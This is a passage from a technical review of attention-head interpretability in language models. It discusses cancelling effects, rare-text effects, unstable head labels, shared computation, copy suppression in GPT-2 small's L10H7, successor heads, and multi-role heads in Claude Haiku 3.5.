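| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% → 61.4% |
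| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% → 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% → 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% → 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% → 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% → 59.8% |

In the case shown in the first row, a researcher who had removed all 14 heads together would have concluded that they hardly matter. But the exact zero depends on the replacement value. When Wang used mean outputs instead, removing both groups lowered the measure by 0.17 nats, although the separate effects still had opposite signs (−0.34 and +0.29).

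The models were also not very good at these tasks, where guessing would get 50% right, so it is unclear how much opposition of this kind to expect in a model that has mastered its task. It does occur in GPT-2 small, where L10H7 and L11H10 oppose the right name in the gift sentences even though the model nearly always completes them correctly.

Two averages over the same runs can move in opposite directions. On the modular task, removing both groups from the smallest model lowered the average output measure by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy from 55.6% to 64.0%. For example, suppose the measure rises from −0.1 to +0.1 on three prompts and falls from 3 to 1 on a fourth. The model then gets three more answers right, but the average measure falls by 0.35.

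Using absolute values prevents cancellation but discards the direction of each effect. Wang ranked all heads by the absolute effect of replacing each one with its mean and took the top 20 in each model. On the hierarchical task, these lists included 9 of the 14 cancellers and 1 of the 27 writers. On the modular task, they included 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers. Someone who studied only the top-ranked heads would have found mainly suppression on the hierarchical task and mainly support on the modular task. Some of the mismatch may arise because Wang ranked heads by their total effects but assigned roles from their direct effects.

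It is safer to report the positive and negative totals separately, along with the share that survives when they are added:

surviving share = |sum of the contributions| / sum of their absolute values

A share near 1 means little has cancelled. For the two groups in the first row, it is 0.04 / 0.54, or about 0.07. Cancellation can be less severe. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models on a task of copying repeated sequences, and split the attribution scores of connections by token position. Adding the signed scores across positions preserved 87 to 93% of their total size.

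Effects can also cancel across tasks. In the smallest model, Wang tested the hierarchical task's cancellers on prompts that asked for antonyms. Removing them lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56, so the group supported the right answer on this task. On prompts that asked for a country's capital, removing either rule task's cancellers raised the right answer's logit, by 0.14 for one group and 0.23 for the other. Head L11H4, a canceller on both rule tasks, slightly supported the right answer on antonyms and had almost no effect on capitals.

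These word tasks used only the right answer's logit, without subtracting a wrong answer's, and this change of measure may explain some of the difference. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the capitals task used the same measure and the cancellers still opposed the right answer there. An average over all the tasks would mix support with suppression, so researchers should report the sign for each task and name the task when they describe a component's role.

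### Effects concentrated on rare text

Suppose removing one head raises the loss by 2 nats on one token in a thousand and has no effect elsewhere, while removing another raises it by 0.002 nats on every token. Both heads have a mean effect of 0.002 nats, even though the first is essential to a few predictions and the second barely affects any single one.

| | Rarely active head | Always active head |
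|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 0.002 nats | 0.002 nats |
| Share of tokens affected | 0.1% | 100% |
| Mean over affected tokens | 2 nats | 0.002 nats |
| A right answer at 50% falls to | 6.8% | 49.9% |

The mean is the product of the next two rows, so reporting those two numbers distinguishes the heads. But the rare head is harder to measure. If its tokens occur independently, a sample of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The standard error is about 32% of the mean with 10,000 tokens and about 3% with a million. Estimates from real text are less precise because rare material tends to cluster in a few documents, so the number of documents matters as well as the number of tokens.

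In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found heads that are active on one kind of text and idle on another. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so even an idle head must attend to something. It puts most of its weight on a token from which it copies almost nothing, usually the first token in the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

Guo and colleagues first produced this behaviour in a one-layer transformer trained on artificial text. Most characters depended only on the character before them, but each *t*, *e* or space was followed by a copy of the character that preceded it. The model's single attention head was active at those three characters, where copying was needed, and idle elsewhere. The MLP layer handled the ordinary transitions.

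They then looked for similar heads in Llama 2-7B. Head L16H25 was active on code from GitHub, but on Wikipedia articles it mostly attended to the first token. Setting its output to zero significantly increased the loss on code but hardly affected the loss on Wikipedia. They chose this head because it was easy to describe when it was active. Many other heads also depended on context, but in less obvious ways.

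If a head matters only for code, its average effect depends on how much code the corpus contains. Suppose removing the head raises the loss by 0.1 nats per token on code and doesn't change it on prose. The mean effect is 0.004 nats if 4% of the sample is code and 0.05 nats if half of it is. Both averages are correct for their samples. If a head's average changes a lot with the mixture of text, the researcher should report a separate average for each kind of text.

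Attention heads are often inactive on a given prompt. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For each prompt, they set the outputs of heads that seemed inactive to zero. On average, they could do this to more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. These heads couldn't necessarily be deleted permanently, because the set changed from prompt to prompt, and a head that is inactive on a history question may be needed to write a computer program.

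Collecting the examples on which a head is most active can reveal a role it rarely plays, but it can also miss one. Earlier research at Anthropic identified a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. When Luger and colleagues collected that head's strongest examples from a broad dataset, none were multiple-choice questions, which make up only a small part of the data. This is consistent with the earlier finding, since the head does select answers when it receives such questions. But testing a suspected role on rare inputs requires a sample that deliberately includes them.

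Another remedy is to subtract a head's typical behaviour and study what remains. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, estimate what a head typically writes for each token in the vocabulary, using its average attention between pairs of tokens across a corpus. The difference between this estimate and the head's output in a particular text is the part that depends on context:

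context-specific part = output in this text − output expected from the averages

At the token "Ada", an induction head may promote "Lovelace" in one document and another surname in the next. Averaging over documents mixes these outputs together and hides most of what the head does in either document, because most of it differs between the two.

Adler and colleagues replaced every head in three Pythia models with its average behaviour. Early in training, this did not increase the loss on real text, but it began to do so at around the time induction appeared. In trained models, heads already known for in-context learning clustered near the top of a ranking by average deviation. Selecting heads for function vectors by deviation worked about as well as selecting them by intervention, and took a single forward pass.

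A large deviation shows that a head responds to context, but not whether it helps or harms the prediction. The ranking also includes heads that track position. Averaging the deviations over a corpus again hides what a head does if it deviates only on rare text, so researchers should look at the distribution of deviations as well as the mean.

### Labels that depend on the sample and the threshold

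Researchers often turn averages into labels by setting a threshold. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested how stable such labels are on prompts that repeat a sequence of tokens, such as A B C D followed later by A B C, where the model should answer D. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. To see whether word frequency mattered, they drew three samples of tokens from each of four frequency bands and from a mixed control set.

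They labelled each head by its average attention from the final position:

| Label | Average attention required |
|---|---|
| Previous-token head | At least 0.20 on the token just before |
| Sink head | At least 0.30 on the first token |
| Induction head | At least 0.15 on the earlier occurrence of the current token |

Each score was divided by its threshold, and the highest result also had to be clearly ahead of the others. Most heads with no clear pattern were labeled "diffuse".

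The labels agreed across draws for 77 to 87% of heads. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7 to 35% of the labels. The labels also depended on how roles were defined. With the usual definition of induction, attention to the token after the earlier occurrence, 86.9% of heads kept their original labels.

Some labels are so common that much of the roughly 80% agreement could arise by chance. In the largest model, 67.2% of heads were sinks, 26.6% diffuse, 4.4% previous-token heads and 1.8% induction heads. Two random assignments with these proportions would agree on about 52% of heads. Almost every induction label could change without much effect on overall agreement, so researchers should report agreement separately for each label, especially the rare ones that interest them most.

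Like the usual induction score, these labels describe only where a head attends. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared twelve ways of scoring a head as inactive, based on its attention, the information available for it to copy, or the size of its output. They set the thresholds so that each score selected about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The two most similar selections had an overlap of only 0.58, measured as the number of heads in both divided by the number in either. In most models, the size of a head's output relative to others in its layer was the best guide to which heads could be removed. Scoring heads only by their attention to the first token missed some inactive heads.

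Differences between samples can also look like differences between roles. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for the circuit that copies tokens in each frequency band. They found different circuits for different bands, which looked like specialisation, but they also found different circuits when they repeated the search within the same band. In the largest model, the overlap between the attention components of two circuits averaged 0.32 within a band and 0.30 between bands.

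Each circuit's supposedly specialised connections also helped when tested on the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The searches seem to have picked different parts of a mechanism with many redundant routes. The tests could detect real specialisation, because in six small transformers that had learned two separate rules, they showed that the circuits differed in both structure and function.

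Before claiming that a component belongs to one kind of input, a researcher should compare the difference between kinds of input with the difference between two samples of the same kind. Repeating the selection of components, keeping those that recur in most repeats, and testing them on the other inputs gives much stronger evidence than selecting components once.

### Components that matter for many tasks

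A component can be important in every sample of a task and still have no role specific to that task. Removing another task's circuit often harmed performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. To find out why, Li and Subramani divided each pair of circuits into shared components and components unique to each circuit.

Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components unique to one task generally harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more, but removing those unique to addition eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Some components are therefore task-specific, but a component isn't necessarily task-specific just because it appears in only one task's circuit.

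In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One head gave the first token 7.9 times as much attention as the rest of the prompt. The other two attended to relevant tokens in every task, which suggests a general role in finding information. Because most of the shared components were MLP layers, the experiment is weaker evidence about heads in general.

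*Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, by Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, provides more direct evidence from retrieval heads, which find relevant facts in long texts. They chose heads separately for each of eight tasks that involve extracting facts from companies' annual reports. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, removing the heads chosen for one task broadly harmed performance on the others. This result counts against naming heads after particular facts, such as "revenue head". It fits a general retrieval role, because all eight tasks require retrieval from the same kind of document. Testing the heads on a task without retrieval would show whether even "retrieval head" is too narrow a name.

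Comparing a selected set of heads with random ones also requires more than one random set. *Inherited Heads* (2026) reports experiments on how audio language models track speakers, with random sets that matched the selected heads in number and layer. Five random sets of 29 heads gave steering accuracies from 0.008 to 0.650 in the model Ultravox, while five sets of 34 heads gave accuracies from 0.133 to 0.158 in Qwen2-Audio. With only one random set, luck could have made the selected heads in Ultravox look either exceptional or ordinary. Researchers should report the results for several random sets and include unrelated tasks in the comparison.

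### Heads that share one computation

A head's average contribution is sometimes hard to interpret because several heads share the computation. Later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs, so training can constrain that sum without determining what each head contributes to it.

Suppose a model needs to add 60% of a value from the previous token and 40% of the same kind of value from the token before that. Two heads can do this in many ways. In the table, a head's strength is the factor by which it multiplies the information it copies.

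| Arrangement | Head 1: attention to the two tokens, strength | Head 2: attention to the two tokens, strength | Combined weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head does everything | 0.6 and 0.4, strength 1 | Any, strength 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| One token each | 1 and 0, strength 0.6 | 0 and 1, strength 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Both heads mix the tokens | 0.8 and 0.2, strength 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.6, strength 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

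The three arrangements produce the same output, but head 1's share of the total weight is 100%, 60% or 50%. That share is definite and measurable in any one trained model, but the task doesn't determine it, so another training run could produce a different share. In the third arrangement, neither head's attention pattern shows the 60:40 rule.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) studies this problem in transformers for which the correct computation is known. The training sequences come from several independent hidden processes. To predict the next token, the model must estimate each process's state separately and update these estimates as new tokens arrive. In similar experiments, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that models store these estimates in orthogonal directions of the residual stream, so a model can update one without changing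 the others.

In some cases each estimate had its own heads, but in others several heads updated one estimate together, or one head contributed to several. The update required for each process determines only the heads' combined contribution. How the heads divided this contribution depended on the statistical structure of the processes, the number of heads available and the course of training. A single head could therefore look meaningless even though the heads together carried out exactly the computation that theory predicted.

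The paper's remedy is a quantity called effective subspace attention, which combines where the heads attend with what they write into the part of the residual stream that holds one estimate. Applied to the simple example, the same idea gives

combined weight on a token = sum over heads of (attention to the token × strength)

The result is 0.6 and 0.4 in all three arrangements. A researcher who used only the attention patterns would see three different mechanisms.

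Heads can also depend on each other. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a one-layer model with two heads that solves an artificial task perfectly. In this task, what the model needs to copy from one token depends on tokens that the head is not attending to. The two heads' outputs interfere to produce the right answer, so averaging either head's output alone would poorly describe the computation.

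It is harder to tell how common this is in ordinary language models, where nobody knows the correct computation in advance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's attention weights into simpler parts without assuming that each part belongs to one head. Most of the parts that determine where the model attends had some weight in every head of their layer, and none was confined to a single head. The paper treats this as weak evidence, because a part may have some weight in a head that doesn't use it for the same computation.

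It is a warning sign when removing a group of heads together has a much larger effect than their separate removals would suggest, as with Gao and Gao's 24 suppressing heads. Self-repair can produce the same pattern, so the researcher should also check whether the heads write in the same direction and whether their combined contribution is easier to describe than their separate ones. If the combined contribution is easier to describe, the role belongs to the group. In a related test on Wang's writers and cancellers, zero-ablating both groups had an effect within 0.09 nats of the sum of their separate effects in every setting, which suggests that the two groups act independently. The gap reached 0.17 nats when mean outputs were used instead, so the evidence for independence is weaker than the zero-ablation results alone would suggest.

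## Attention heads studied on chosen prompts and on ordinary text

For a few attention heads, researchers have detailed results both from prompts written for one task and from ordinary text. The behavior they saw on those prompts was usually real, but it was often a small or untypical part of what the head does.

### A head that seemed to oppose the right answer

The best-documented case is L10H7 in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found that it lowers the logit of the right name in the gift sentences. Olsson and colleagues had already found similar heads that do the opposite of induction on repeated random tokens, lowering the logit of the token that came next the first time. On this evidence such heads look like faults, because they make the model worse at the task being tested.

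McDougall and colleagues traced both behaviours to copy suppression, in which a head attends to a token that earlier components are copying and lowers its logit. In the gift sentences, the name mover heads predict the right name, so L10H7 lowers that name's logit, though not by enough to change the answer. On repeated random tokens, induction heads predict the next token and a suppressing head lowers its logit. Copying gives the right answer in both tasks, so suppressing it hurts performance.

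On web text, copying is often a mistake. In one passage about Adobe users' easy-to-guess passwords, the model tends to predict another "Adobe" after "Adobe". L10H7 makes that repetition less likely and the correct continuation, "passwords", more likely. Over a sample of OpenWebText, removing the head's direct contribution raised the loss by about 0.010 nats, and removing only its influence through later components raised it by 0.0016. The head therefore helps the model on average, although it hurts performance on the task where researchers first noticed it.

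McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on both tasks to see whether the two narrow findings had a common cause. Among heads with positive scores on both, the scores were strongly correlated. The correlation is weaker evidence for a common cause because it leaves out all other heads, and a later comparison on web text found heads that do only one of the two tasks. The evidence for L10H7 itself comes from more direct tests.

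### Testing copy suppression in the weights and on web text

The first test uses the weights to examine the output-value part of the head. For each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head would change every logit if it attended only to that token. If the head suppresses what it attends to, the token's own logit should be among those that fall most. It was one of the ten that fell most for 84.70% of tokens. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

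The second test concerns the query-key part. The researchers gave the head a query that represents the prediction of one token and compared its attention scores for every token in the vocabulary. The predicted token got the highest score in 95.72% of cases.

They also tested a less interesting explanation for this result. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, so the head might just match similar vectors. But when the query represented a token in the text instead of one the model was predicting, the matching token typically ranked between 60th and 80th. This suggests that the head responds much more to predictions than to repetition.

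Both tests assume an idealised input, in which the head receives one token or one prediction in isolation. To check the first test on real text, McDougall and colleagues examined every case in a sample of OpenWebText where the head gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention. In 78.24% of these cases, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most, which is close to the figure from the weights.

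They also looked at the predictions where the head helps most. The top 5% of predictions account for half of the total loss reduction, and the researchers sampled from these. They counted an example as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- Before the head acted, a token from earlier in the text was among the model's ten likeliest predictions.
- That token was one of the two to which the head attended most.
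- Its logit was among the ten that the head lowered most.

About 80% of the sampled examples qualified. A sample like this is a good way to find out what a head is useful for, but it leaves out the other half of the benefit and every case where the head does harm.

L10H7 makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better, and its average benefit is what remains after these effects nearly cancel. Most heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 small have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions. Finding that a late head works against the right answer on some set of prompts is therefore, on its own, weak evidence about the head's role.

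### What the figure of 76.9% means

The figure of 76.9% for L10H7 comes from an ablation that keeps only the claimed mechanism. McDougall and colleagues built it in three steps:

1. They split the head's output at each position into one vector for each token it attends to.
2. They kept the vectors only from the 5% of source tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages.
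3. From each remaining vector, they kept only the part that acts on the attended token's own logit, and only where that part lowers it.

They then compared the altered model with the intact one by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the intact model gives token *t* the probability *p*(*t*) and the altered model gives it *q*(*t*), then

*D* = sum over tokens of *p*(*t*) × ln(*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*))

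This is zero when the predictions are identical. Averaging over OpenWebText, they defined

effect explained = 1 − *D*(only copy suppression kept) / *D*(whole direct contribution replaced by its average)

For example, if replacing the whole contribution gives a divergence of 0.10 and keeping only copy suppression gives 0.02, the mechanism explains 80% of the effect. The measured figure was 76.9%. Applying only step 2 preserved 95.2% of the effect and applying only step 3 preserved 81.1%, so most of the loss comes from restricting what the head writes, and relatively little from restricting which tokens it writes about. On the 1% of predictions where removing the head matters most, the mechanism explained 88.1%.

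The answer changes with the measure:

| What the researchers compared | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Movement of the predictions (KL divergence) | 76.9% |
| Net change in loss | 82% |
| Absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Absolute change in loss, for the 1% of predictions with the largest changes | 73.3% |

Errors in opposite directions cancel in the net change but not in the absolute change. Copy suppression therefore accounts well for the head's average usefulness and its large effects, but poorly for the many small changes the head makes to individual predictions. The claim that copy suppression explains 76.9% of what L10H7 does is true only for the measure used to calculate that figure.

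McDougall and colleagues also applied the same ablation to the other heads in layers 9 to 11, which gives a baseline for the figure. The ablation preserved more than 50% of the effect for many of these heads. L10H7 scored highest, as expected, but the procedure also gives fairly good scores to heads that have a different role.

One reason may be that the procedure keeps the head's real attention weights for the surviving tokens, so it doesn't have to predict how strongly the head will attend. A harder version, which computed attention to each token only from how strongly the model was predicting that token, recovered 25% of the effect. Allowing for related words, and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, raised the figure to 61%. In 39 of the 57 worst failures, the head was attending most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues think these are cases of copy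 suppression that their formula missed. That is plausible, but it means nobody yet has a good rule for when the head acts.

"Copy" is also slightly too narrow. When the head attended strongly to a token in web text, that token was among the ten most suppressed, but not the most suppressed, in 42% of cases. In nine out of ten of these cases, the most suppressed token was a related form. For example, when the head attended to "prisons", it mainly suppressed "prison".

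So L10H7 does lower the score of the correct name, but the role this suggested has not held up. It is less clear why the head exists. Removing its direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident, so the head may have developed to limit overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues list this as one of several theories, and point out that a head may form during training for one reason and later do something else.

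### Suppressing heads in other models

Researchers need to test a head in another model separately, even if it resembles L10H7 on a narrow task. In Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, McDougall and colleagues found heads that suppress copying on web text, but more weakly than L10H7 does. On the gift sentences, those models showed no clear split between heads that support the right name and heads that oppose it.

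Suppression can also help on a narrow task. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looks for suppressing heads in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers replaced one head at a time with its average and chose the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the correct name over the repeated one. All three chosen heads attend to the second occurrence of the repeated name, with average weights of 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53. The repeated name is the wrong answer, so suppressing it supports the right one. Because this selection used template sentences, it does not show what the heads mostly do in ordinary text.

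*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a third variant in small models that sort lists. One head copies and another suppresses the copying head's output. Both heads work in parallel in the same layer, so the suppressing head doesn't receive the copying head's output and can't be correcting its errors as L10H7 might. Removing the suppressing head leaves accuracy unchanged and raises the loss slightly.

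### Successor heads

Another well-known role, the successor head, began with a test of what a head can do. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". They used the weights to calculate which logits a head would raise if it attended only to "Monday". The head passed for that token if "Tuesday" scored higher than every other day. They repeated this for numbers, months, letters and other sequences, and called a head a successor head if it passed for more than half of the tokens.

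They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia-1.4B, one head, L12H0, scored eight times as high as the next best. But like the copying test for name mover heads, this test assumes perfect attention. It also compares logits only within a sequence, so it can't show what else the head does.

Gould and colleagues ran two further experiments on L12H0, using text from the Pile. In the first, they collected 64 passages where the next token continues a numbered list, such as a "(B)" after an "(A)" or a footnote 3 after a footnote 2. They replaced each head's direct contribution with its average, and in all 64 passages the correct token's logit fell most when they replaced L12H0's.

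Then they took 128 random passages of 512 tokens and replaced L12H0's direct contribution at every position. They added up the loss increases wherever the replacement did harm, and sorted them by the kind of prediction involved. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's benefit. Another 33.1% came from three other behaviours, and 28.7% fitted none of the categories. The three other behaviours were:

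- **Acronyms:** after "Medical Research Council Technology (", the head promotes the initials.
- **Copying:** the head promotes a token from earlier in the passage.
- **Greater-than:** the head promotes a later item in a sequence that isn't the very next one, such as "third" after "first".

One experiment conditioned on numbered lists, where L12H0 was always the most important head by direct effect. The other conditioned on predictions that L12H0 improved, and succession accounted for well under half of the total improvement.

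Gould and colleagues repeated the second experiment with other kinds of effect and another replacement value. The table gives each behaviour's share of the loss reduction.

| Effect and replacement | Succession | Acronyms | Greater-than | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, resample | 33% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Total, mean | 27% | 8.2% | 10% | 8.4% |
| Total, resample | 30% | 6.5% | 11% | 6.2% |
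| Indirect, mean | 6.5% | 2.8% | 12% | 9.0% |
| Indirect, resample | 5.8% | 2.7% | 11% | 8% |

Succession is the largest named category for both direct and total effects, with every replacement tested. But for total effects, the four named behaviours together account for at most 54% of the benefit. Succession accounts for very little of the head's effect through later components.

The categories are also rough. For instance, an example counted as copying if the correct token had already appeared and was among the five tokens the head attended to most, which can happen by coincidence. The shares cover only predictions that the head improved, so they don't show how it makes others worse.

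Greater-than may not be a separate role. The head's weights favour later items in a sequence over earlier ones, so some of these cases could be succession that skips past the next item. Acronyms are harder to explain this way, because turning the words of a name into initials has little to do with counting. Gould and colleagues considered the combination of succession and acronyms the clearest example then known of a head in a language model with two distinct roles. The name "successor head" still fits the largest identified part of what L12H0 does, but it is not a full description.

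### How many heads have more than one role

A polysemantic attention head performs several unrelated operations. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 small to estimate how common such heads are.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer, to break the joint output of its 12 heads into features. Each feature is a direction made up of 12 segments, one for each head, so they could estimate how much a feature belongs to a head:

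head's share of a feature = length of that head's segment / sum of the lengths of all 12 segments

For every head, they took the ten features with the highest shares, looked at the text that activated them and judged whether the features were related.

| Judgement of the top ten features | Heads |
|---|---|
| All related | 14 (9.7%) |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 (5.5%) |
| Two clear groups | 4 (2.7%) |
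| Several unrelated groups | 118 (81.9%) |

Counting only the first row as possible single-role heads gives an estimate that about 90% of heads perform at least two tasks. Ignoring the minor exceptions lowers the estimate to about 85%.

Kissane and colleagues regard their estimate as a lower bound. An unrelated feature is evidence that a head has a second role, but ten related features don't rule one out, since the eleventh might be different. The estimate could also be too high, because whether features count as related depends on how broadly the annotator groups them. All ten features of L5H10 track the subject of the text, but the subjects differ, so the head went into the last row. It could as easily count as a head with one general role. The researchers could interpret only about 80% of a sample of features across the model, and 60% in layer 8.

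More importantly, the estimate counts a head's roles without measuring how much each one contributes. A head could owe nearly all of its effect on ordinary text to one operation and still count as polysemantic because of a few rare features. The 90% figure is a good reason not to assume that a head has only one role, but it doesn't justify rejecting a measured main role, such as copy suppression in L10H7. The autoencoder for layer 10 contained features that suppress an earlier token, and their largest segment belonged to L10H7, which supports the copy suppression account by a different method.

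Kissane and colleagues checked one polysemantic head, L10H2, without using the autoencoder. Its features had suggested that it copies digits, as in a series of captions numbered "Image 2/8" and "Image 5/8", and that it also completes web addresses. They wrote a set of prompts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing L10H2 had the largest effect on the loss in both sets, so either set alone would have suggested an incomplete role for the head.

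Looking at features can also make a correct but overly general role more precise. L5H1 and L5H5 both count as induction heads, but the features suggested that L5H1 acts only when at least two tokens match, a condition the original test had not revealed. Kissane and colleagues confirmed this on repeated random tokens. L5H1's induction score rose from below 0.3 with a one-token match to above 0.7 with longer matches, while L5H5 already scored 0.7 with one. The condition also held on real text. When they changed a token in passages with longer matches so that only one token still matched, L5H1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5 kept a score of 0.43.

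Heads in newer models can also serve several purposes. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports experiments that strengthen a head's attention between chosen pairs of words and measure the effect on translation. Adjusting certain heads in EuroLLM, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 helped with different word relations, languages and grammatical problems. These results show that adjusting those heads can be useful in several ways, but they do not show that the heads divide their normal work in the same way.

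*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats such heads as a reason to distrust naming heads after the tasks on which researchers found them. It adds that a list of separate names hides how heads relate to each other. Kadem and Zheng raise a related problem for ablation. Removing a polysemantic head disrupts all of its functions together, so the damage shows that the head matters but not which function was responsible.

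An attention head can have several roles without its output being ambiguous to later components. Luger and colleagues explain that a neuron writes in only one direction, so later components need other neurons to distinguish its meanings. A head can write in many directions and use different ones for different roles, so a researcher can in principle separate the roles too.

### Three roles in one head

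Luger and colleagues found a clear example in Claude Haiku 3.5 when they revisited attention heads from earlier experiments at Anthropic. They used HeadVis, a tool that collects passages from a broad dataset and shows where a head attends and which features are involved.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model had adapted to every width. One early head helps by attending from a line break to the previous one and calculates the line's width using information from character-counting heads in the layer before.

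Luger and colleagues saw the same head do two other things in a broad sample of text. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It also attends between the parts of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

The three behaviours might have been one if the head's internal vectors were similar in all three cases. To check, Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The queries, keys and outputs each fell into separate groups for line breaks, years and words. The researchers treat this as a source of hypotheses rather than proof, because vectors can vary a lot along a direction that doesn't affect attention. A stronger test would replace the head with three simpler ones and check whether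 together they reproduce its output.

The head does have the line-width role, along with two others. Most of the examples the researchers browsed seemed to fit one of these three behaviours, but that impression doesn't show how much of the head's effect comes from each.

Luger and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment that corrected the description drawn from ordinary text. When they changed the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the examples nor the features had suggested that it would stop there. Varying one input at a time was therefore better for finding the limits of the head's role, although broad text was better for discovering the role in the first place.

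### One instance of a broader operation

The second head had been found on multiple-choice questions. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Haiku 3.5 when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as answers A, B and C. A small group of heads attended to the right option because a "correct answer" feature was active there. To test this, the researchers weakened the feature on B and added it to A or C, which changed the model's answer. They label heads by their role on the prompt studied, and don't expect the same heads to have only that role on broader text.

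One of these was the answer-selecting head whose strongest examples in a broad dataset included no multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues applied principal component analysis to it and saw one continuous cloud with no separate groups. The features were more informative. In every example they examined, the head copied content from the attended token, and it chose that token by matching a sign that the model was about to produce relevant content with content that the model had marked as relevant. In one text the relevant content was a sentiment label, and in another it concerned which of two speakers was talking.

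The head's weights suggest that it has a single role rather than a collection of separate roles with a similar outline, even though the features involved were completely different in each case. Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the weights that produce the head's keys. The other features that ended up near it represented other kinds of relevant content, although they point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream. When the researchers did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, the nearby features were all about years.

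Their best guess is that the head has one role and that selecting answers is an instance of it. They are not fully convinced, since they looked at only a handful of examples and can't yet state the role precisely enough to test it on new ones. This imprecision is a serious weakness, because "copies relevant content" could describe many heads, and it would be hard to recognise an example that contradicts it.

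### The odd city out

A controlled test of the third head gave an almost perfect result, but it only partly matched the head's behaviour on ordinary text. The head's top tokens were mostly places, along with some people and teams, but the pattern in its examples was obscure. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although he is better known for playing for the Nets. This suggested that the head tends not to attend between things that belong together.

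To test the idea, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say they are all in one country, though one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head's attention from the country's name was stronger to the foreign city than to any other city. Choosing a city at random would give about 20%.

The head's weights make it unlikely that the 98% came from a quirk of the sentences. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the head's query for a country and its keys for cities, after subtracting the averages. It was −0.47 on average for the country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of 0.17, so the head's weights reverse an existing association.

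Yet when Luger and colleagues returned to the broad dataset knowing what to look for, many examples didn't fit. Some had nothing to do with places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out.

One puzzling example did fit after a closer look. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian organisation and written Zambian features there. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. A mismatch between countries therefore raises the head's attention, but 0.87 is far above that median, so something else about "Ivory Coast" must contribute.

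Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated part of what this head does with places. Their experiments concern only where the head attends. Determining what it then writes, and whether that helps the model predict anything, would require testing its output on ordinary text.

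## Self-repair, or why removal and direct contribution give different numbers

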